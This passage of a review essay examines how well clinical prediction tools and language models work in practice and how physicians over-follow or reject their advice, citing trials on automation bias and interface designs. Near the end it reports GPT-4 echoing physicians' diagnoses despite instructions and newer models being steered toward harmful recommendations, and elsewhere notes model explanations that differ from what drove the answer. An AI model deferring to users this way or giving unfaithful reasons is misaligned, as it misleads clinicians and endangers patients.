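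A model that is good at naming diseases may also be poor at estimating probabilities, which patients need when deciding about CPR. In five primary-care cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview estimated the chance of disease before and after a test about as well as the older GPT-4, with a clear improvement for only one test. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, how long cancer patients would live. In one group of lung cancer patients, its average error was 2.35 years, close to the 2.16 years of a statistical model trained on similar patients. But it was worse than the statistical models at ranking patients by risk for all five cancers studied. Its probabilities were also often poorly calibrated, and it tended to underestimate long survival. Doctors who have a good specialized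 score should usually prefer it to a chatbot's estimate.

### A new hospital or a later year

The best-known failure of this kind is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, built it into its software, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model independently on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all patients. It could have helped few patients, because only 183 of the 2,552 with sepsis both triggered an alert and went without prompt antibiotics.

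The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was overhauling its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of sepsis, relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics as a warning sign, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients. These changes are sensible, but a hospital can't judge the new version's accuracy from the old version's results. It would need to test the new version on its own patients, and test it again when treatment or record-keeping changes.

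Grove and Meehl were less worried about moving a formula from one clinic to another. If it beats clinicians by 20% in several places, they argued, it could lose half of that lead in a new clinic and still be ahead. This argument is reasonable when the lead is large and the patients are similar. But nobody could tell from Epic's reported AUC whether the model was more accurate than doctors, or how much accuracy it could lose before it did worse than them.

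A model's accuracy can also change because the patients differ. GPT-5.6 Sol's average error in predicting lung cancer survival rose from 2.35 years in one group of patients to 4.70 in another from different institutions. The statistical models that Zambrano Chaves and colleagues trained separately on each group had almost the same increase, from about 2.2 to 4.3 years. Evidently, survival was harder to predict in the second group, or the records made it harder to measure. A hospital's own doctors may find those patients harder too, so it should compare them with the model on the same patients.

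### Treatment hidden in the data

Even a model that is accurate at its own hospital can give dangerous advice. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the standard example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

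Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but a hospital gives them intensive care and only 5% die. Among its other pneumonia patients, 10% die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a 5% risk for the patients with asthma, and it would do well in a test at the same hospital. But if doctors send these patients home because of that prediction, about 20% or more will die. The model predicts the risk of death under current care, which doesn't show who can safely go without that care.

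The researchers noticed the asthma rule because that model's rules were written in words. Their most accurate model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, but they chose a simpler one with an AUC of 0.77 because they could read and correct it. They feared that the network had learned other, similar patterns that nobody would notice. They gave up a lot of accuracy, but the test score could not show which of the network's predictions were safe to act on.

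The data can also reflect what doctors already suspect, because their suspicions guide which tests they order, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warned. Researchers at Michigan re-examined the original Epic model in 2024 and found this problem. When they counted only the scores it produced before doctors had recognized and begun treating sepsis, it ranked patients about as well as guessing.

### What the records count as right

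Researchers need a record of the outcome to score a prediction, and that record is often a clinician's opinion. For example, in 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Hospital staff made their own predictions beforehand and later judged the results. Grove and Meehl suspect that this inflated the staff's score, since people who expect a patient to improve may be quicker to see improvement. Even so, the scale correctly predicted 90% of the full remissions, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists.

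The AMIE study has a related weakness. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which was usually just the clinician's conclusion. Many urgent complaints clear up by themselves, so nobody finds out whether the conclusion was right. The clinicians had also received AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced them, some of AMIE's apparent accuracy came from its own suggestions. Brodeur and colleagues did find somewhat higher accuracy for the 52 patients without a confirming test than for the other 46, but the difference may be due to chance or to the 52 having simpler illnesses.

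The problem is worse for models that recommend treatment. A record shows which treatment a patient had and what followed, but not what would have followed from another treatment. Scoring a model on agreement with the recorded choice, as the tests of ClinicNet and Watson did, does not solve this problem. To find out whether a model's choices are better than the doctors', researchers need a randomized trial or a careful comparison of similar patients who had different treatments.

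### Predictions that make themselves true

When a prediction leads doctors to stop treatment, it can cause the outcome it forecast. Suppose a model predicts no chance of recovery for 100 unconscious patients, but 10 of them would recover with two more weeks of intensive care. If the doctors believe the model and withdraw care from all 100, all of them die. The records then show 100 correct predictions, although 10 were wrong, and a new model trained on these records will be even more likely to predict that such patients won't recover.

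The resuscitation scores could produce the same effect. Karim and colleagues found four patients who did well after CPR despite a PIHCA score below 3%. If the hospitals had treated 3% as a strict cut-off for attempting CPR, these patients would have died, and nobody would have known that the score was wrong about them.

In 2025 Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed mathematically that a model can harm patients once doctors start using it and still rank patients by risk as well as it did before, so monitoring its accuracy will not reveal the harm. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the model before doctors see its predictions, or by studying hospitals where doctors continue treatment for longer. Even then, they have to look at patients whose doctors withdrew care for other reasons, since those patients' deaths also make pessimistic predictions look right.

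### When the condition is rare

A model with unchanged sensitivity and specificity can be much less useful where the condition is less common. Suppose that it flags 85% of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). In a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill and the model flags 170 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 who are well. The chance that a flagged patient is ill is

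170 / (170 + 80) = 68%.

In a clinic where only 2% have the condition, 20 of every 1,000 are ill and the model flags 17. It also flags 98 of the 980 who are well, so the chance is

17 / (17 + 98) ≈ 15%.

A doctor who learned to trust the model's warnings on the ward would usually be wrong to act on them in the clinic. A negative result, however, is more reassuring in the clinic, where only 3 of the 885 patients the model clears are ill (0.3%), compared with 30 of 750 on the ward (4%).

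The Epic model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% in Michigan, where about 7% of patients had sepsis. These figures give a 12% chance that a patient with an alert had sepsis, which matches what Wong and colleagues measured. For every flagged patient who had sepsis, staff had to check about seven who did not.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change too, because patients in a clinic tend to have milder disease than those on a ward. Similarly, a model trained where a condition is common will usually overestimate its probability where it is rare, until someone recalibrates the model on local patients.

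### What a doctor should know about a model

The doctor of the 78-year-old man with pneumonia estimated that he had a 5% chance of surviving CPR in good condition, and the model estimated 15%. To decide how much to rely on the model, she would need to know how patients with that score have recently fared at her hospital, or at one with similar patients and care. Calibration near 10%, the man's threshold for choosing CPR, matters more here than overall accuracy. If 14 in 100 such patients did well, the model's error would not change his choice, but if 8 in 100 did, CPR would be the wrong choice for him. She would also need to know whether the figures leave out patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, as PIHCA's do, because such figures may not apply to someone whose doctors are considering one.

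To compare herself with the model, a doctor would also need some record of her own accuracy. Few doctors have one, but Grove and Meehl argue that keeping one takes little work. The doctor writes down her prediction before looking at the model's, and a clerk counts how often each was right. This takes a few hundred cases. Suppose that after 100 patients the doctor and the model have disagreed on 30, and the model was right in 20 of those cases. A split at least that uneven would happen about one time in ten even if they were equally good. If the proportions stay the same over 300 patients, the model is right in 60 of 90 disagreements, which would happen by chance only about one time in 500. For rare outcomes, she would need many more patients and would have to pool her records with colleagues'.

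Finally, she should know which facts the model uses and what treatment it assumes. Otherwise she can't tell whether something she knows about the man is new information, like the broken leg, or is already included in the 15%. If he had a severe reaction to a drug this morning and the score uses only values from admission, she has a good reason to depart from it. If she is worried about his kidneys and the score already includes kidney function, lowering the estimate would count the same fact twice.

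## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

A doctor who knows that a model is right 85% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right about a particular patient, so she can make a mistake by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice.

Following wrong advice is a commission error, and missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it is an omission error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the usual definition of automation bias, which includes both errors. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes omission errors among doctors who read mammograms with a computer's help. When the computer failed to mark an abnormality, a significant number of them took no action, and some treated the missing mark as reassurance when the image was ambiguous.

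### Why clinicians stop checking

Busy doctors have little attention to spare for checking advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. A doctor with one patient may reread the chart when a warning surprises her, but with twenty patients she may just accept the warning.

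Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, say that trust, workload and risk influence whether people use automation, but that people differ so much that their use of it is hard to predict. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites research in which people were less likely to question a system once they thought it was right at least 70% of the time. That threshold is low for medicine, because a system that only just meets it is wrong in three cases out of ten.

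People also defer more to advice that is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A doctor can look up a drug dose in a minute, but she would need the records of several hundred similar patients to check an estimated 15% chance of surviving CPR.

Some of this deference is sensible. If a tool is wrong once in 100 cases and each check takes five minutes, a doctor who checks everything spends more than eight hours to find one error. That is worthwhile if the error could kill someone, but not if it would only lead to an unnecessary blood test. But a doctor who skips checks out of habit probably hasn't weighed the time against the possible harm.

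*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates of the size of automation bias. In the studies that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed in 2012, clinicians dropped a correct judgment for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. For example, if clinicians would be wrong in 20% of cases without advice, they would be wrong in about 25% with wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues suggested that inexperience, overconfidence, mental workload, trust and screen design might influence automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that later research has not settled which of these matter consistently.

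### Physicians with training in AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who have learned how language models fail catch the models' mistakes. The study took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual resources.

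The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. The other received them after the researchers had inserted serious errors into three. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final choice and the next steps they proposed. The graders did not know which group a physician was in.

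Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group offered flawed advice listed the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Viewing the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

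The effect of a single piece of wrong advice was probably larger than 14 points, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, they differed by about 28 points on the other three.

Some of that difference may not be automation bias, because good advice may have raised the comparison group's scores. Suppose that physicians would have scored 75% on the three cases with no advice, 85% with good advice and 57% with bad advice. Then 10 of the 28 points would be the benefit of good advice, and 18 would be harm from bad advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the two effects. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, found that physicians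 can also do better with explicit warnings.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect with images. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

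This comparison also mixes lost help with harm. To measure the harm directly, researchers need to know what each clinician would have decided alone.

### Answers corrected and answers spoiled

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded how often physicians followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries and gave each of them 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a program in which a language model searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own.

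Before seeing CORA's answer, the physicians were right in 521 of the 736 decisions, or 70.8%. Afterward they corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones:

521 + 110 − 23 = 608, or 82.6%.

Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 did worse. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time, because nobody reconsidered their answers without CORA.

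Chanda and colleagues used two measures of how well the physicians relied on CORA. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong answers that physicians corrected when CORA was right, which was 110 of 171 (64.3%). Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that they kept when CORA was wrong, which was 31 of 48 (64.6%).

A physician who always knew when to follow CORA would score 100% on both measures. One who always followed it would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never did would score the reverse. A physician who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score about 50% on both. These physicians did somewhat better than that, so they were not following the program blindly.

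The physicians' more common mistake was to reject right advice, which they did 61 times (171 − 110). They gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 17 times. Oddly, they also changed six right answers to wrong ones after CORA had agreed with them. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher if they had copied it. If they had accepted all of its right advice and rejected all of its wrong advice, they would have been right in 692 decisions (94%), an improvement more than twice as large.

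### When a citation seems to support the answer

The physicians relied on CORA very differently depending on whether they thought that at least one of its citations supported its answer.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | corrected 93 of 121 (76.9%) | corrected 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | kept 8 of 23 (34.8%) | kept 23 of 25 (92%) |

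Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always resisted it. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues point out that no passage can support a wrong answer, so the physicians must have mistaken a passage on the right subject for evidence. For instance, a paragraph may discuss the right drug for the right disease without establishing whether this patient should take the drug.

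It was still reasonable for physicians to give weight to the citations. Among disagreements in which either CORA or the physician was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) in the left column, where the citation seemed supportive, and in 50 of 75 (67%) in the right column. But a seemingly supportive citation was a weaker sign that CORA was right than the physicians needed. Once they saw one, they hardly distinguished good advice from bad, and gave up their own answer 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong.

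The physicians rarely gave up their own answer, which also makes their 92% resistance to wrong advice in the right column less impressive. They changed their answer in only 19 of those 75 disagreements, although CORA was right twice as often as they were. They rejected 23 wrong answers from CORA and 33 right ones.

These findings rest on few cases, especially the 23 in which a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomly assign convincing citations to answers. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. An experiment that randomly attached good, irrelevant or no citations to right and wrong answers could show how much the citations themselves matter.

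### The same physicians with a less accurate model

The 12-point gain depended on CORA being right much more often than the physicians. Suppose the physicians still corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers when the model was right and gave up 35.4% of their right answers when it was wrong. A model with twice as many errors as CORA, spread over the questions in the same way, would be wrong in 96 of the 521 cases that the physicians first got right. It would also be wrong in 88 of the 215 that they first got wrong, and right in the other 127. The physicians would then correct 0.643 × 127 ≈ 82 wrong answers and give up 0.354 × 96 ≈ 34 right ones. The table repeats this calculation for other models, leaving out the six odd cases.

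| Model's accuracy | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Physicians' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% (half CORA's errors) | 124 | 9 | 86.5% |
| 87.5% (CORA) | 110 | 17 | 83.4% |
| 75% (twice the errors) | 82 | 34 | 77.3% |
| 62.5% (three times) | 53 | 51 | 71.1% |
| 50% (four times) | 25 | 68 | 65.0% |

When the model is 62.5% accurate, its advice barely raises the physicians' accuracy above the 70.8% they scored alone. At 50%, it clearly lowers their accuracy. With a better model than CORA, wrong advice becomes a minor problem, and the physicians lose the most accuracy by rejecting right advice. They end up more than seven percentage points less accurate than the model.

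Physicians might limit the damage from a poor model by coming to trust it less, but they would first have to find out that it was poor. The physicians in Chanda's study never learned whether an answer was right, and doctors in practice often don't either.

Rosbach and colleagues provide a real example with a weaker model. They asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with help from a program that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The percentage matters because a standard DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumor cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that threshold, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

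The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 560 assisted estimates, the experts went from wrong to right 29 times after good advice and from right to wrong 38 times after bad advice. By this measure the program did slightly more harm than good, as the calculation above would suggest for such a model. Yet the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. Both results can be true because a small slip from 23% to 27% crosses the 25% threshold, but a large improvement from 70% to 50% does not.

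Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. That isn't comparable with the 35% of right answers that Chanda's physicians gave up after wrong advice, because the 560 include all the estimates for which the program was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. Chanda's rate calculated the same way would be 17 of 736, or 2.3%. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the program, since an expert who says 26% one week may well say 24% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without advice, so we can't tell how often this happens.

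### Ten seconds per image

The pathology experts had a limit of ten seconds per image for half of the images. They adopted wrong advice equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 cases each. But in those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it.

They also gave the program more weight with the countdown than without it, about 0.48 versus 0.41. If an expert correctly estimated 20% for a sample and the program estimated 40%, these weights would move her estimate to about 28% without the countdown and 30% with it. In both cases, she would wrongly send the sample for the DNA test.

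When two advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best policy is to weight them equally, so a weight near one half is not in itself a bias. The experts' mistake was to give the program considerable weight even when its estimate was worse than their own, though they gave it less weight in those cases.

More experienced experts relied on the program less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its figure), those with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, after adjustment for confidence. This would have led them to follow less of its bad advice but also less of its good advice.

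Doctors can't rely on a feeling of doubt to know when to check a program's advice. The experts felt surer of their estimates with the program than without it, and those who felt surer while using it relied on it more. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a tool suggested the right answer and 40% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy.

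### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Rejected advice is easiest to count in prescribing software, which interrupts a doctor with a warning when, for example, two drugs interact. The doctor can override the alert by dismissing it and prescribing anyway. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

Many overrides are correct. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in American outpatient care, of which doctors overrode 53%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% appropriate. So out of 100 alerts, doctors rightly overrode about 28 and wrongly overrode about 25. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. An override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of whether doctors are ignoring good advice.

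Frequent false alarms also give doctors a reason to stop reading alerts. A doctor in Michigan who dismissed every alert from Epic's sepsis model unread would have been right about seven times in eight, but would have missed every patient the model could have helped her find. Dismissing alerts this way is the reverse of automation bias but has much the same cause. In both cases, the doctor relies on the tool's general reputation instead of looking at the individual patient.

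### Planted errors and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from written cases or single images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the same observation about randomized studies of language models in diagnosis. Chanda and Rosbach used mistakes that real models had made. Qazi planted errors in half of the flawed group's cases, and Dratsch planted them in 12 of 40 mammograms. Such experiments can measure the harm from a wrong recommendation but not the harm from a tool in use, which also depends on how often the tool is wrong. For example, if wrong advice lowers a physician's score by 28 points but only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the average loss is 1.4 points.

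Rare errors may also be harder to catch. Parasuraman and Riley list a system's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how closely people monitor it, and a doctor who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to examine the next one. An experiment with six cases can't reproduce such a long run. Chanda's physicians also had to commit to an answer and judge every citation before they could change their minds. Doctors on a ward don't have to do either, so they may defer more. But they can also examine the patient again, ask a colleague, or notice the next day that the treatment isn't working.

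None of these four experiments measured omission errors, because the tool always gave an answer. To measure these errors, a study would have to include problems that the tool failed to mention and compare how often clinicians found them with and without the tool.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians in ordinary practice accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. They could catch the other errors by looking at the recording, but a doctor who doubts a predicted chance of survival has no such recording to check.

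## Which designs help clinicians rely on a model only when it is right?

CORA's advice made the physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues more accurate, but their accuracy would have improved almost twice as much if they had followed the advice only when it was right. Researchers have tried to close gaps like this one by changing what clinicians see, when they see it and what they must do before deciding. Simply making clinicians more suspicious of a model isn't enough, because they would then reject more of its right advice as well as its wrong advice. A good test of a remedy therefore counts both how often clinicians follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, but many experiments don't measure both.

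### Explaining the answer

A doctor who can see the reasons for a model's answer might notice when the reasons are bad. Regulatory guidance recommended explanations as a protection against model errors before anyone had established that they worked. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with 457 clinicians in 13 American states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which often comes from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a model estimated how likely each cause was. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the estimate.

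Without a model, clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This could have alerted clinicians to the model's bias, but only if they understood what the highlighting meant and asked why a lung problem would show up in the bones.

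A later test found little added benefit from highlighted images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a highlighted image. The 0.8-point gain from adding the highlighted image was not statistically significant.

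Written explanations have done better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without help, and others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

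Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. But GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when asked for only a diagnosis, so radiologists who simply copied its answers would have gained five percentage points in accuracy. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over a diagnosis alone was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant. A study that attached different explanations to identical answers would show more clearly what explanations add.

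Persuasive reasons can also do harm. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. They also cite evidence that the reasoning a language model gives to justify an answer can differ from what the answer depended on. Citations did similar harm in Chanda's experiment when they seemed to support a wrong answer. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so it couldn't detect this harm, as its authors acknowledge.

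Explanations are probably most useful when they contain a claim the clinician can check. In one example from *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a language model listed fever among a patient's symptoms. A physician objected that the case description mentioned no fever, and the model corrected itself, since the patient's temperature was only 99.6°F (37.6°C). The physician could check the claim just by rereading the case. It is much harder to check whether a highlighted patch of an X-ray justifies a diagnosis.

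### Withholding doubtful predictions

Selective prediction means showing a model's output only where it is likely to be reliable. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested it in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2026) with 259 clinicians in nine states, again using patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, so the tool could show a prediction for one and withhold it for another.

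Everyone treated three written cases without a model and then six with one. For those six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction, plus enough right ones to make up about 11% of the total withheld. These are the results for the doubtful predictions:

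| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who got treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who got no treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed about 31 when they had no model and 42 when the model abstained. Overall accuracy was not significantly lower than with no model, but Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure.

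Researchers who simulate selective prediction usually assume that a doctor who sees no prediction will decide as if she had no tool. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why she may not. She may take a missing pneumonia prediction to mean that the model found no pneumonia, even though clinicians in the study had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions she does see may also draw her attention. If she sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, heart failure may come to mind more easily.

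The same could happen with a resuscitation score. Suppose the screen shows no figure for the 78-year-old man with pneumonia because the hospital has treated too few patients like him. His doctor may read the blank as a sign that his chances are too poor to estimate. A message giving the reason might prevent this, but it would need testing.

Experience with decision support may help too. Among clinicians who had never used it, the rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher when the model abstained than when they had no model. Among those who had used it, the difference was 2 points. But the experienced group was also older and contained more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so experience may not be the reason.

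Abstention may not explain all of the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians always saw the cases without a model first, and missed treatment then rose by about the same amount whether or not they saw the doubtful predictions. Tiredness could have contributed in both groups. A third group with no model in any of the nine cases would have shown how much it contributed.

A real tool can't look up the true diagnosis, so it must estimate which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. Suppose a tool makes 100 predictions, 80 of them right, and withholds half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. It then shows 82 predictions, 10 of them wrong, and withholds 8 correct ones that could have helped. The share of wrong predictions among those shown falls from 20% to 12%. But doctors may check the remaining predictions less carefully if they believe the tool has already removed the doubtful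 ones.

### Showing how far to trust each answer

A tool can instead show every answer with a signal of how likely it is to be right. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

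A control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other physicians also saw its accuracy on a standard test, which was meant to set their general expectations, and a numerical rating and traffic-light color for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

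The 7.6-point gain is an average over three sound recommendations and three flawed ones. If the signals didn't change scores when the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was flawed. But they might also have discouraged physicians from following some sound advice. If that lowered scores on the sound cases by four points, the gain on the flawed ones would be about 19.

This difference matters a great deal when a model is usually right. If only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the signals raise the average score by about 0.8 points in the first scenario (0.05 × 15.2) but lower it by about 2.8 points in the second (0.05 × 19.2 − 0.95 × 4). A signal that helps in an experiment with many planted errors could therefore do harm on a ward.

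The ratings were the average from three language models of different families, not from ChatGPT itself. This is sensible because a model that makes a mistake may also rate the mistaken answer highly. But several models may share an error learned from similar text, and their ratings would then not reveal it. Planted errors are probably easier for other models to detect than shared ones.

Physicians' own confidence is a poor substitute for such a signal. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports a trial of a diagnostic language model called Prof. Valmed. When physicians used the model, their accuracy rose from 22% to 33% and their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, so their overconfidence grew from 17 to 24 percentage points.

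### Asking for the doctor's answer first

A doctor who sees a model's answer before forming her own may stay too close to it, which is called anchoring. In an essay for *Time*, Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University test of a tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans. The tool helped expert radiologists find them but also raised false alarms. The Duke team recommended that radiologists read each scan carefully before consulting the tool.

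In a randomized trial of 70 American physicians, Everett and colleagues compared showing a model's opinion before and after the physicians gave their own. The model was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its opinion with the physician's and criticize both. In one group, 27 physicians could see its diagnoses and proposed next steps first. The other 43 answered using conventional resources, then saw the model's opinion and could revise their answers. The six cases and the scoring were the same as in the 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues, where access to GPT-4 had made no clear difference.

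| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the model's opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and neither group did better than the model alone, whose median score was about 90%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the case that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), even though answering first was supposed to protect the physician's judgment.

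This doesn't mean that physicians who see the model's opinion first are better at telling right advice from wrong. The model scored well above the unaided physicians, so anything that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. If the model were less accurate than the physicians, following it more closely would tend to lower their scores. The physicians who answered first mostly made good use of the advice. After they saw it, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

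The physicians also influenced the model. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. When the physician had answered first, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model did this despite instructions to disregard the physician's answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's opinion can also steer newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, toward better or worse recommendations.

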